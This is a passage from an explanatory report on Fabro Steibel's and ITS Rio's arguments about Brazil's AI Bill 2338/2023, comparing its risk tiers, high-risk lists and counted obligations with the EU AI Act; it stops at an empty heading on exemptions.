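# Fabro Steibel on how Brazil should regulate AI, compared with the EU AI Act

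## Steibel, the Brazilian AI bill and the EU AI Act

Fabro Steibel is the executive director of the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), a non-profit research institute that works on technology law and policy. He has argued before both houses of Brazil's Congress about how the country should regulate artificial intelligence. Brazil has no general AI law. The main candidate is Bill 2338/2023, which the Senate approved in December 2024 but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, has not yet voted on. The bill resembles the European Union's AI Act in many respects, and much of the debate in Brazil is about how close the resemblance should be.

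In *Dois axiomas para regulação de AI no Brasil* (2022) ("Two axioms for regulating AI in Brazil"), Steibel argued that duties should grow with the risk of each use of AI, and he opposed a single set of rules for all AI. He would spare startups, university spin-offs and low-risk uses most of the regulatory burden. In *O dilema dos Guarda-chuvas* (2025) ("The umbrella dilemma"), he proposed that the existing supervisor in each field should prevail, such as the Central Bank in finance.

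### Steibel and ITS Rio

Steibel came to AI from media research and open government, the study of how public bodies publish information and consult citizens. The World Economic Forum's *Fabro Steibel* lists a doctorate in communications from the University of Leeds and an affiliation with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and the e-Governance Conference's *Fabro Steibel* (2024) describes him as a lawyer. BrCris, a Brazilian research database, lists him as a member of the National Data Protection Council, which advises the ANPD, Brazil's national data protection authority. Bill 2338 would make the ANPD the coordinator of AI oversight. Steibel therefore has a formal tie to an institution whose powers he argues about, but his 2025 proposals would narrow those powers, so they are hard to read as loyalty to the authority.

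ITS Rio does research, runs courses and takes part in policy debates. Its institutional page describes it as an independent organisation that works with universities, civil society, companies and government agencies, and whose mission is to help Brazil and the Global South respond well to new technology. Other members of the institute also speak on the AI bill, including its co-founder Sérgio Branco. He told a congressional hearing in August 2026 that compulsory payment for copyrighted training material could drive AI training abroad and shut out startups, according to the shorthand record in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026). His testimony is not evidence of Steibel's own view.

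The institutional page names no funders, so these figures come from the grant-makers. The largest recorded grants are from Luminate, a philanthropic organisation that the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. Luminate's *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro (ITS) 2017 Grant* lists $575,000 in 2017, partly for work on algorithmic accountability, and $900,000 in 2019. The Ford Foundation gave $200,000 in 2013 and $125,000 in 2015 for work on an open internet and on Brazil's internet and data protection laws. The grant most relevant here is from the Rockefeller Foundation, whose *Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade do Rio de Janeiro 2023* lists $167,900, running to June 2025, for a debate on technology in which AI regulation and similar developments "often disregard local values and cultures". The foundation presumably has some sympathy for the view that Brazil should not simply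 import foreign rules. These records don't show whether technology companies also fund the institute, a fair question for anyone who argues for lighter duties on industry.

### Principles-based and risk-based regulation

Principles-based regulation states general aims, such as fairness or transparency, and attaches few specific duties to them. Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could cause more harm, ranging from no special duties to a ban.

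A company might receive two thousand applications for one job, rank them with software, and read only the top tenth. A principles-based law would say that the system should be fair and transparent. It would not specify what the company must check before using the software, which records to keep, or what to tell a rejected applicant who asks why. The applicant could go to court, where a judge would have to work out what fairness required in her case.

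Brazil nearly adopted a law of this kind. The Brazilian Report describes Bill 21/2020, the predecessor of Bill 2338, as principles-based regulation without specific provisions on rights and obligations. The bill also allowed further AI rules only when absolutely necessary and after a regulatory impact assessment. In 2022, Steibel objected that the bill treated all AI alike.

A risk-based law first classifies how an AI system is used. AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), an English copy of the bill as first introduced, lists screening and filtering job candidates as a high-risk use, which means that companies may use such systems only under extra duties. A supplier of hiring software would have to assess the software's risk before selling it, and an algorithmic impact assessment would follow. The same supplier would have far fewer duties for a spelling checker,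 but would still have to keep a record of the assessment that placed it outside the high-risk list.

The bill also gave the applicant rights regardless of the tier. The company would have to tell her beforehand that it would use software in making the decision. She could ask for an explanation, including the main factors in her case, and the company would have fifteen days to reply, which it could extend once by another fifteen. If the decision significantly affected her interests, she could contest it and ask for human review.

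Bill 2338 has its own list of twelve principles, so one statute can combine the two approaches. Legal 500's *Brazil Is Not Waiting for an AI Act* points out that the hiring software is an AI application that also involves an employment decision and processes personal data, and that Brazil's data protection law and its rules against discrimination already apply to it. A Brazilian AI act would add duties that apply before harm occurs and specify what the company owes the applicant.

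### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the best-known risk-based law. It bans a short list of practices, including social scoring and techniques that harm vulnerable people by exploiting their vulnerability. The next tier covers high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit, education and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. Providers of these systems must manage risks, document the systems and design them so that people can oversee them. A lighter tier requires disclosure. For example, chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. The Act imposes no special duties for most other software, such as spam filters.

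General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, fit these tiers badly because one model serves thousands of uses. The Act therefore has separate rules for their providers, who must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them for systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

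These parts start at different times. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers of those models since August 2026. The dates for the high-risk duties are less settled. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI inside regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Even on the original timetable, the high-risk rules for hiring would have applied for only four months by December 2026, and with a postponement they would not have applied at all. People who want Brazil to follow Europe and people who warn against it are therefore both arguing mostly from the text of the high-risk rules and from forecasts of compliance costs.

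Mendes and Kira (2023), in *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, acknowledge that the original Bill 2338 mirrors the European law in many ways, including a similar definition of AI, duties tailored to risk, a similar high-risk list and a ban on uses such as social scoring. They deny that it is a transplant, and point to the individual rights described above, the means to enforce them, and the rules on civil liability. The rights are a real difference, but Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur of the commission that drafted the bill, so on this point she is defending her own work.

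### How Bill 2338 came about

The Chamber of Deputies passed Bill 21/2020 in September 2021. According to The Brazilian Report, senators thought the bill was moving too fast and was too thin for the problems it addressed. On 17 February 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a commission of jurists to prepare a replacement. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it. The commission delivered its draft that December, and Pacheco introduced it as Bill 2338 in May 2023.

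That first version had two upper tiers, excessive risk and high risk. In the excessive-risk tier, the bill prohibited subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups and social scoring by the state. It also restricted police use of continuous remote biometric identification in public places, such as live facial recognition, by requiring both a specific federal law and a judge's authorisation. The high-risk tier had fourteen entries, including credit scoring, medical applications, the administration of justice and border control. A public authority could add to the list after consulting the relevant sector's regulator.

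The Senate then spent a year and a half on the text. In December 2023 Senator Marcos Pontes proposed a version without impact assessments or the chapters on rights and governance, which Mendes and Kira called a setback. The temporary committee on AI instead followed its rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, the member responsible for drafting its report and proposed text. On 28 November 2024 Gomes presented a softer text. Data Privacy Brasil, which had publicly opposed the dilution of the bill, reports in *The artificial intelligence legislation in Brazil* that he removed protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs, at the request of the National Confederation of Industry. Brownpipe's *Senado aprova marco regulatório para inteligência artificial no Brasil* notes that the approved text also left social media algorithms off the high-risk list.

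The committee considered 197 amendments and approved its text on 5 December 2024. The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December. The approved bill kept the risk tiers and added autonomous weapons to the prohibited uses. It made the ANPD the main regulator, according to Covington's *Key votes expected on Brazil's artificial intelligence legal framework* (2024), and required assessment results to be published, except for trade secrets. Fines could reach R$50 million (about $8.9 million). Companies would also have to pay rights holders for copyrighted works used to train commercial systems, a rule the Rio Times considers stricter than the approach of the EU, Japan or the United States.

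### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The Chamber sent the bill to a special committee on 29 April 2025, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) scheduled ten hearings from June to September, on subjects including models of regulation, copyright and the use of AI in public services. Regional seminars and an international seminar were to follow, and Ribeiro was to write his opinion by 25 November 2025.

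He had not published one by then. On 10 December a coalition of civil society groups asked him to release his text and allow time to study it, as Transparência Brasil's *Open letter* (2025) records. That month the federal government sent Congress its own bill, 6237/2025, to create the SIA, the network of authorities that would oversee AI. Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil's AI Act* explains that only the Executive may propose new administrative structures, so the Chamber has to combine the two bills before or during its vote.

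The next timetable also failed. Hugo Motta, the Chamber's Speaker, agreed with Ribeiro on an opinion by 19 May 2026 and a full-house vote on 27 May, but TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) reports that neither took place. On 9 June, Motta ruled out a vote that week because he wanted agreement with the Senate first and Ribeiro was still drafting, according to O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026). By mid-July, the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported. At the hearing of 3 August, the chair, Patrícia Blanco, said that her council was still anxiously waiting for Ribeiro's report.

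Legal 500 attributes the delay to substantive conflict over who regulates, who pays and who is liable, and adds that big technology bills with organised opponents rarely move in a campaign year. The second explanation is now weaker, because the elections are over and the bill has not visibly advanced. When Motta set out his plans on 28 October, he spoke of electoral reform and rules for campaigning on digital platforms, and Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta quer votar sistema distrital misto e regras para redes sociais* does not mention the AI bill. On 5 November, Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, still treated it as a bill before the Chamber. On 2 December, Motta announced a push to speed up voting, but the bills that Jornal de Brasília's *Hugo Motta anuncia esforço para acelerar votações na Câmara* (2026) expected to benefit concerned the budget and the regulation of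 big technology companies.

A vote before the end of the year therefore looks unlikely. If the Chamber approves the bill with significant changes, it must go back to the Senate. Meanwhile, in June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a narrower bill on the rights of AI consumers, which includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, as TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reported.

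Steibel spoke at three points in this history. He addressed the Senate on 28 April 2022, while the commission of jurists was at work, and again in March 2024, while the Senate's committee was revising Bill 2338. His slides for the Chamber are dated 6 August 2025, one day after the session that the special committee's plan had set aside for startups and national competitiveness. The 2022 slides mainly list two problems and two axioms, and the 2025 slides mainly list amendments to particular articles. Both sets include little of the reasoning.

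## Principles, risk rules and the limits of copying Europe

### The two axioms

Steibel was the first guest to speak when the Senate's commission of jurists opened its public hearings on 28 April 2022. The chair had asked the panel whether a law needs to define AI and what it should regulate. Steibel answered with two rules he called axioms, both aimed at Bill 21/2020, the earlier principles-based bill.

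Most critics of that bill thought it too weak. According to Barbieri Advogados, civil society groups and legal scholars complained that it gave fundamental rights too little protection. Steibel instead told the jurists that the bill's design was mostly about risk, according to the Senado Federal's transcript of the hearing. He illustrated this outlook with an MIT exercise in which a driverless car must hit either a child or an elderly person, and he thought it left out innovation. His opening slide showed a robot with at least three uses of AI, none of them very risky and all in need of investment.

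His first axiom was that a law should define kinds of AI ("species") instead of, or at least in addition to, AI as a whole ("genus"). He accepted borrowing a general definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose AI principles Brazil has signed. He admired how the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act went further, with a definition that referred to an annex listing techniques such as machine learning. Techniques missing from the list would stay outside the law until legislators decided otherwise, which would protect low-risk products and future inventions. He contrasted AI with computer networks, the subject of the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law. People had agreed on what a computer network was, he said, but had disagreed about what AI was for at least thirty years.

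The second axiom was that the law's structure should contain a scale, which Steibel's slide described as a way to separate what the state should ban from what it should encourage. He read the European proposal as having four steps. The first banned some practices. The second required certification and similar checks for high-risk systems, in which he included smart toys. The third covered a vaguer group that he linked to personal data. The fourth would give small providers and users easier access and cheaper documentation because their AI offered benefits and little risk.

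Steibel reads the second half of the Commission's proposal loosely. Its third part was about disclosure. A package of support measures helped small firms, including those with high-risk systems. The Commission had not created a tier of AI to encourage. Steibel largely added that tier himself, and he seems to have cared about it most.

He also told the jurists that Brazil would have to adapt the European lists completely. Brazil's software industry relies heavily on open-source code, so the list of techniques might need to differ. Police use of facial recognition carries a different risk in a country where racism is more structural. He suggested that agriculture might deserve encouragement.

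### Facial recognition, spam filters and cattle

Suppose the police use cameras to compare faces in a crowd with photographs of wanted people, and an email company runs a spam filter. Under the first axiom, legislators would write a list of techniques. A list that includes machine learning would cover both programs, since both usually learn from labelled examples. A list that names only facial recognition would leave out the spam filter but still cover too much. Steibel pointed out that farmers use facial recognition to find sick cattle, and he warned that heavy liability for facial recognition in general would make Brazil a consumer of the technology rather than a producer, while China was already developing it well.

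The three systems are easy to sort under the second axiom. A false match by the police cameras can put an innocent person in a cell, so this use should be banned or tightly restricted. The other two systems need few rules or none, because a mistake by the spam filter leaves an email in the wrong folder, and a mistake about a cow means the farmer pays for a visit from the vet.

An AI system's level of risk depends on who is affected and how badly, and hardly at all on the technique. Steibel also gave the example of a driverless farm vehicle that checks whether soil is moist enough for sowing, which has little in common with a driverless car on a public road. At a Chinese bus depot, he had seen a camera inspect tyres every week, where staff had checked them every six months. He credited it with a 40 per cent saving in fuel, which seems very high for tyre checks alone, but the machine was plainly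 harmless. These examples support a scale of risk and undermine the idea of defining AI by its kinds, at least if "kinds" means techniques, as he had said it mainly did.

Two computer scientists on the panel also preferred regulation based on effects. Virgílio Almeida, of the Federal University of Minas Gerais, suggested that regulation should start from the impact of AI systems and not be very specific about the technology. Ig Bittencourt, of the Federal University of Alagoas, recalled an older program that had given a diabetic patient a fatal dose of insulin. The program used hand-written rules instead of machine learning, so a law limited to machine learning would not have covered it.

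Legislators in both places took this route. The final EU AI Act dropped the Commission's annex, which covered machine learning, logic-based systems and statistical methods and so excluded very little. The Act defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Bill 2338 has a similarly broad definition. Both texts distinguish between systems mainly by how they are used, so they fit Steibel's axiom about scale well but not his axiom about definitions.

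### The case for a law of principles

Loren Spíndola of ABES, the Brazilian association of software companies, argued the opposing case at the same hearing. She liked much of Bill 21/2020, including its exclusion of simple automation. She said that without that exclusion, the law would end up regulating Excel.

She argued that nobody can predict what AI will be able to do in a year or even a month, so a statute that tries to anticipate future cases will either hold the technology back or have no effect. AI companies also operate worldwide and can't easily follow different rules in each country. If Brazil acted drastically on something it did not yet understand, companies and researchers would leave.

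Spíndola's proposal still left room for binding rules. The law would state principles and a direction, and each field's existing regulators would make rules for particular uses as needed. Her example was Linda, a Brazilian system that looks for signs of breast cancer in infrared images, which matters in a public health service short of mammography machines. Anvisa, the health products regulator, had examined its accuracy, data and test results, and authorised it only on condition that a doctor makes the decision. Brazil had no AI law, yet this system had faced closer scrutiny than a general AI statute would probably provide. Spíndola compared the arrangement to that of the United States, where the White House had given federal agencies ten principles to apply in their own fields.

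Such a law has precedents. Tanara Lauschner, a computer scientist at the Federal University of Amazonas, described the Marco Civil as a law of principles, and Almeida, who had worked in government when it passed, called it a success. Japan took a similar approach in its 2025 AI law, which ABES (2025) describes as a set of general guidelines that rely on voluntary cooperation, with no risk classes or specific penalties.

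Estela Aranha, a member of the commission of jurists, responded to Spíndola by describing another cancer system. An American company had trained it on hypothetical cases written by doctors at one leading hospital, and some of the treatments it recommended were unavailable in other countries' public health systems. Aranha knew a woman who had her breasts removed on its recommendation and later learned that the operation had been unnecessary. Aranha asked what criteria Anvisa would use to approve such a system, and whether every agency would invent its own. She added that hospitals that buy these systems also need legal certainty. Spíndola replied that training a system on so little data was irresponsible, and that Anvisa had insisted on human supervision for Linda.

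Her reply works for medicine, where a strong regulator, Anvisa, already checks products before anyone uses them. It doesn't help someone rejected by hiring software, because recruitment has no such regulator. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* (Figueira, Garrote and Zanatta, 2024) reports that many scholars, lawyers and civil society organisations reject a regime of minimal state intervention and self-regulation through ethics. Their objection seems right for fields without a specialist regulator, but Spíndola's case is much stronger in fields that have one.

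Spíndola and Steibel agreed more than their views of Bill 21/2020 suggest. She asked for a text of principles "with a risk approach", and both wanted light rules for harmless systems. But Steibel would have defined the risk levels in the statute, where a company could look up its own, while Spíndola would have made companies wait for an agency to decide.

### Open and closed lists of risks

If the scale is in the statute, someone has to be able to update it. Steibel raised this problem when he returned to the Senate on 26 March 2024. His slides for *O caminho do meio* (2024) ("The middle way") list three dangers. The first is whether to define risks in an open or a closed way, and the slide places the EU AI Act and Bill 2338 side by side. The slide gives no answer, so we can't tell from it which he preferred.

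With a closed list, a system is high-risk only if the list names its use. Companies can tell which rules apply, but a harmful new use isn't covered until legislators amend the list. An open list combines examples with criteria, and an authority can add any use that meets the criteria. This covers new harms sooner, but companies risk having a product they launched under light rules later reclassified as high-risk.

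The EU's high-risk list names uses in eight areas. The Commission can add a use within those areas without new legislation, but only if it is at least as dangerous as the uses already listed. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the addition. Adding a ninth area would require a new law. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does a narrow clerical task, but systems that profile people are never exempt.

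When Steibel spoke, Bill 2338 set no such boundary. The authority could add any use that met at least one of several criteria, such as harm to vulnerable groups or damage that is hard to reverse. The text the Senate approved nine months later kept a similar power and gave it to the SIA, the planned network of authorities.

The European Commission could not on its own classify a companionship chatbot for lonely teenagers as high-risk, because it fits none of the eight areas in the EU AI Act. A Brazilian authority probably could, because the users are vulnerable.

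The two laws also differ on bans. Only new legislation can extend the European list of prohibited practices. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), a network of Brazilian digital rights groups, reads Bill 2338 as allowing regulators to ban further uses of AI but not to lift bans set by Congress. A company could reasonably object to this more strongly than to an open high-risk list, since a ban would force it to withdraw the product. Spíndola's point about unpredictable technology supports lists that can change, though she would have left the matter to the agencies from the start.

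### The European regulatory tree

In his 2024 slides, Steibel also listed the danger that Brazil would forget "the European puzzle". The slide has only that phrase. In September 2024 his institute, ITS Rio, published *Árvore Regulatória na União Europeia* ("Regulatory tree in the European Union"), an unsigned paper whose argument fits the phrase.

ITS Rio compares EU digital law to a tree. The trunk is a common strategy called the Digital Decade, and the branches are separate laws, including the AI Act and laws on data, consumer protection, cybersecurity and digital markets. The AI Act's drafters could leave many matters out because other laws already covered them, so a country that copies the Act alone gets only part of the system. The institute warns that such an import risks being "incomplete and ineffective".

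The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any processing of personal data, whether or not the software uses AI. If a company wants to train hiring software on old job applications, the AI Act sets standards for the quality of the training data, but the GDPR governs whether the company may use those applications at all and what it must tell the applicants. A country that had the AI Act but no data protection law would have standards for the quality of training data without a data protection law governing whether companies may use it.

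Product safety works in a similar way. The AI Act places few duties on the makers of most household gadgets that contain AI, but the EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires them to sell safe products, warn buyers of dangers and recall unsafe ones. If a country without such a law copied the AI Act, it would leave a gap or have to expand the high-risk list to fill it.

ITS Rio notes that Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, took inspiration from the GDPR. The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention in significant decisions that software makes alone. The LGPD lets people ask for a review of such decisions, but in 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the requirement that a person carry it out. The right to human review in Bill 2338 would fill this gap. The Chamber's science and technology committee has also approved a bill that applies data protection rules to the data that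 AI systems use, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* (2026).

Brazil's Consumer Defence Code of 1990 forbids the sale of highly dangerous products, requires warnings and recalls, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Brazil* lists the federal and state consumer authorities among the bodies that already cover AI products, and adds that courts and public prosecutors deal with harms such as discrimination. Brazil therefore has product safety law, but it lacks the EU's close link between AI rules and the safety checks for machinery, toys and other regulated products.

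The argument is more persuasive for online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services and algorithms create. The AI Act can therefore leave most recommendation algorithms off its high-risk list without leaving them unregulated. The Brazilian Senate also left social media algorithms off its list, but Brazil has not passed a counterpart to the Digital Services Act. The same omission therefore has a different effect in Brazil, which is what ITS Rio warned about.

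Still, ITS Rio describes how the European laws are linked but does not identify any article of Bill 2338 that would fail because Brazil lacks a supporting law. The European framework is also less settled than the tree metaphor suggests. ITS Rio expected a directive on liability for harm from AI to complement the Act, but the Commission has since withdrawn that proposal. Mendes and Kira point out that the Brazilian bill has its own liability rules, so it depends less on other laws in this area.

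The argument also leaves open how strict a Brazilian law should be. If the AI Act works only alongside related laws, Brazil could borrow less of the Act or pass more of those related laws. In his slides, Steibel leans towards the second option, at least on employment, where his formula for more jobs was to regulate AI, carry out the national AI strategy and use other laws as well.

The argument also differs in emphasis from Steibel's position in 2022, when he treated the structure of the European proposal as something Brazil could borrow if it rewrote the lists. If the tree argument is right, Brazil would need to adapt parts of the structure too.

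### Whether Bill 2338 copies Europe

ITS Rio believes Brazil is already copying the EU. It calls Bill 2338 strongly inspired by the AI Act and cites the "Brussels effect", a term from a 2020 book by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. The institute uses the term to describe how other countries base their rules on EU decisions or replicate them. It concludes that the Brazilian debate is skewed towards reproducing a model that can work properly only in Europe.

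The bill's defenders reject this. In *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA* ("Brazil should not copy Europe or Texas to regulate AI"), Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) write that the approved bill is in no way a copy, and that critics cannot simply reuse their objections to the AI Act against it. Bruno Bioni founded the research group Data Privacy Brasil, Laura Schertel Mendes was the jurists' rapporteur, and Almeida is the computer scientist who had urged the jurists to start from impacts. They point to the four substitute texts that the Senate's rapporteur presented after public hearings. They say Europe centralised supervision and wrote more than 200 pages of prescriptive rules that may soon be obsolete, while Brazil wrote a more flexible text that relies on existing agencies.

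As an example of this scale, they say that an AI system for irrigation would need neither an impact assessment nor an explanation of its decisions, but a system that decides who gets social assistance would have to meet stricter requirements. Steibel could have used the same example in 2022.

Some of the differences they identify are real, including the more open lists and the liability rules. But their description of the Brazilian approach as regulation after the fact is hard to reconcile with bans and impact assessments that apply before anyone is harmed. The length of the AI Act is also weak evidence of a difference, since ITS Rio counted more obligations in the Brazilian bill.

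People close to the drafting disagree about how much Brazil borrowed, or at least emphasize different things. Rodrigo Pacheco, who introduced the bill, writes in his preface to *Inteligência Artificial* (2026, edited by Bioni, Alves and colleagues) that Brazil escaped the "trap" of copying foreign models. But in *Regulation of artificial intelligence in Brazil* (2024), Ana Frazão, who sat on the commission of jurists, presents the risk classification as inspired by the European Act. Covington & Burling's *Brazil's Senate Committee Publishes AI Report and Draft AI Law* describes wider sources, including earlier Brazilian bills, public comments and the jurists' own research on OECD countries. It is probably fairest to say that Brazil took the tiers from Europe, added rights and liability rules, and decided for itself who can change the lists.

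The timing explains part of the dispute. ITS Rio published its report three months before the Senate approved the bill, and the Senate softened the text in between. Bioni and his co-authors were defending the later version.

Both sides want rules that get stricter as risk increases, and both say that Brazil should not copy a foreign law and that an AI law needs support from other policies. Bioni and colleagues ask the Chamber for shared data spaces to train AI and a stronger role for the competition authority, which correspond to two branches of ITS Rio's tree, and Steibel's 2024 slides describe interoperability as a unique opportunity. The two sides disagree about the bill itself. Its defenders think that the Senate has already made it Brazilian and that the Chamber should improve and strengthen it. ITS Rio thought that Brazil still had to create a regulation that suited its own laws and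 circumstances.

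## How many obligations Brazil should impose, and on whom

### The middle path

The "middle path" in the title of Steibel's March 2024 talk to the Senate is a law that fosters both protection and innovation. On one slide he wrote that innovation in AI is not a synonym for Big Tech, and that innovating means widening access to rights. If he is right, a rule that delays a useful product not only reduces profits but also leaves people who need the product without it.

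Most of his examples came from health. One Brazilian startup had attracted the Gates Foundation with AI meant to reduce the overuse of antibiotics, and another, Hilab, was making blood counts easier to get. He also showed a chatbot that researchers at the University of Campinas had built around Brazilian Portuguese and Brazilian subjects, and argued that Brazilian generative AI would be cheaper and better suited to the country.

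Both startups are good examples of AI that widens access, but they also complicate his argument because they could end up in the tier with the most duties. Bill 2338 treats AI that assists diagnosis or medical procedures as high-risk when it poses a relevant risk to people's physical or mental integrity. Software that influences a doctor's choice of antibiotic can pose such a risk, since a bad recommendation can leave an infection untreated.

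Steibel also warned the Senate about imposing equal obligations on large and small firms. He gave no reason on the slide, but the main argument is probably about fixed costs. Suppose testing and documenting a medical system costs R$200,000. A company with a thousand client hospitals can recover that by charging each of them R$200, while a startup with ten clients needs R$20,000 from each.

Six weeks later, his institute, ITS Rio, sent Senator Gomes's office an unsigned note on the consequences. *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024) argued that large companies can spread out compliance costs, so successful startups would sell themselves to large companies and some university projects would never start. It cited an estimate, which it attributed to the EU's impact assessment, that high-risk uses consume 4 to 5 per cent of available investment. That figure is a forecast, and a flat percentage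 would burden large and small firms in proportion to their investment. The argument needs evidence about fixed costs, which the note doesn't provide.

### Counting the duties

ITS Rio's main evidence that Bill 2338 is burdensome is a count of its obligations. The institute adapted a method from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which had tabulated the duties in the EU AI Act by the companies they bind and the uses of AI they cover. ITS Rio's table for the Brazilian bill reduces the six European kinds of actor to Brazil's three (developer, deployer and distributor) and adds a category for duties that apply only to the public sector.

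ITS Rio's *Matriz comparada de obrigações* (June 2025 edition) counts 68 duties in the Brazilian bill and 43 in the European Act. Of the 68, 14 apply to any use of AI, 31 to high-risk uses, 9 to generative AI and 14 to the public sector. The institute also found that the Brazilian bill spreads its duties more widely among actors. In the bill, 34 of the 68 duties fall on all three actors, while in the Act 41 of the 43 fall on the developer and only 14 on the distributor.

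The totals have changed a good deal. ITS Rio published the first edition of its *Matriz comparada de obrigações* in 2024 and revised it 15 days later, after the Senate's rapporteur published a new draft. It revised the matrix again for the softer text of November 2024.

| Edition | Bill 2338 | EU AI Act | Brazilian duties for the public sector only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2024 | 58 | 39 | 10 |
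| 11 June 2024 | 69 | 39 | 14 |
| 28 November 2024 | 56 | 39 | 12 |
| 23 June 2025 | 68 | 43 | 14 |

The institute doesn't explain why the European figure rose from 39 to 43. The EU AI Act did not change between November 2024 and June 2025, so the increase must come from a change in how duties were counted.

Finer counting also explains part of the Brazilian rise from 56 to 68. Article 18, on the governance of high-risk systems, supplied four entries in November and thirteen in June, because the approved text lists measures for deployers and developers separately and ITS Rio counted every item. Four items on the deployers' list, including reliability tests and steps against bias, have near-copies on the developers' list. The article on paying copyright holders went from one entry to four. The June edition lowered the count elsewhere by dropping the criteria authorities use to classify systems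 as high-risk, which the November edition had counted although they are hardly duties on companies.

ITS Rio divided the European law less finely. The European entries printed in the 2024 editions are whole articles, so the duty to establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system counts as one obligation. If ITS Rio had split the European articles as finely, the gap would probably be smaller and might disappear.

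ITS Rio also reports, incorrectly, that the EU AI Act has no specific duties for the public sector. Article 27 requires public bodies, along with private providers of public services and some banks and insurers, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most listed high-risk systems. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems, and may not use one that its provider has failed to register. The mistake probably arose because the institute created the public-sector category for Brazil but left the IAPP's European list unchanged.

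### Who carries the duties

The table is more useful for showing who would have to do what. Of the 68 Brazilian entries, 60 apply to the developer, 43 to the deployer and 36 to the distributor. All three actors share 34 entries, including all 14 for the public sector. Without those 14, the three share 20 of the remaining 54 duties, and 22 of the 54, or about 41 per cent, apply to the distributor, compared with a third in Europe. Brazil spreads its duties more widely than the EU, but the headline figure exaggerates the difference.

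Sharing obligations can still cause problems. Suppose a software house writes a hiring program, a reseller supplies it and a supermarket chain uses it to reject an applicant. On ITS Rio's reading, all three owe her an explanation. The supermarket has her file and the software house understands the model, but the reseller may know nothing about either. The EU AI Act gives her a right to an explanation from the deployer, here the supermarket. The Brazilian rule is better for her because none of the three can send her elsewhere, but the reseller has to prepare for questions it may not be able to answer. This example supports Steibel's worry about small firms better than the total of 68 does.

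Low-risk AI would carry far fewer obligations. A private company that uses a low-risk system but didn't develop it would have eight, including telling people about the system, protecting their data, avoiding discrimination and reporting serious incidents. Some of these largely repeat existing law. A developer of the same system would have up to 14, but five of those concern copyright and apply only if the developer trains the system on protected works.

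One article Steibel quotes in his 2025 slides lets the authorities decide when to simplify or waive the duties for general-purpose AI.

### The national AI plan

Three days after the June 2025 edition, ITS Rio applied its count to the national AI plan (PBIA), the federal government's programme for developing and using AI. *Análise da relação entre o Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (2025) covers the 37 actions the plan expects to have an immediate impact and classes 20 of them as high-risk. Fourteen of those would face up to 59 obligations, and the other six, which also use generative AI, up to 68. The high-risk group includes ten of the 13 health actions and four of the eight education actions.

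One of the six would transcribe remote consultations in the public health service, with a budget of about R$2.5 million. ITS Rio points out that private providers already have similar tools and would face fewer duties, which it warns could worsen inequality in access to technology. It concludes that Congress and the government are pursuing conflicting aims, and that the plan's budget leaves out the cost of compliance.

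The institute presents these numbers as ceilings, but some are too high. Its figure of 68 adds up the duties of everyone in the supply chain. If the health ministry bought the transcription system from a company and only used it, the ministry would have at most 43 duties by the institute's own matrix. For a low-risk service that would answer Brazilians abroad, the institute gives a ceiling of 37, including all 14 public-sector duties. But the matrix marks eight of those 14 as applying only to high-risk systems, so the ceiling should be 29. A project that weighs cattle with a 3D camera has 14 duties, five of them about copyright.

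The institute calls each duty a "brake". Six of the public-sector duties require the state to pursue general aims. One of these aims is to encourage the development of Brazilian AI systems, which is hard to describe as a brake on Brazilian AI.

ITS Rio acknowledges that its classification is also uncertain, because nobody can know which systems will be high-risk until someone assesses them under the law. Where it had doubts, it chose the stricter reading. Even so, it classified quality control of food purchases for school meals as high-risk, but not a project on retinal anomalies.

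One would expect a high share of high-risk projects when a government puts AI into hospitals, schools and policing. One action would predict which pupils are likely to drop out of school, and another would manage footage from police body cameras. Errors in either could do serious damage. The institute's point about money is stronger. The dropout project has R$500,000 a year and could face up to 59 duties, while a farm advice service with R$85 million could face up to 37. Small public projects in sensitive fields will need a compliance budget, which the plan apparently doesn't provide.

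### Four exemptions

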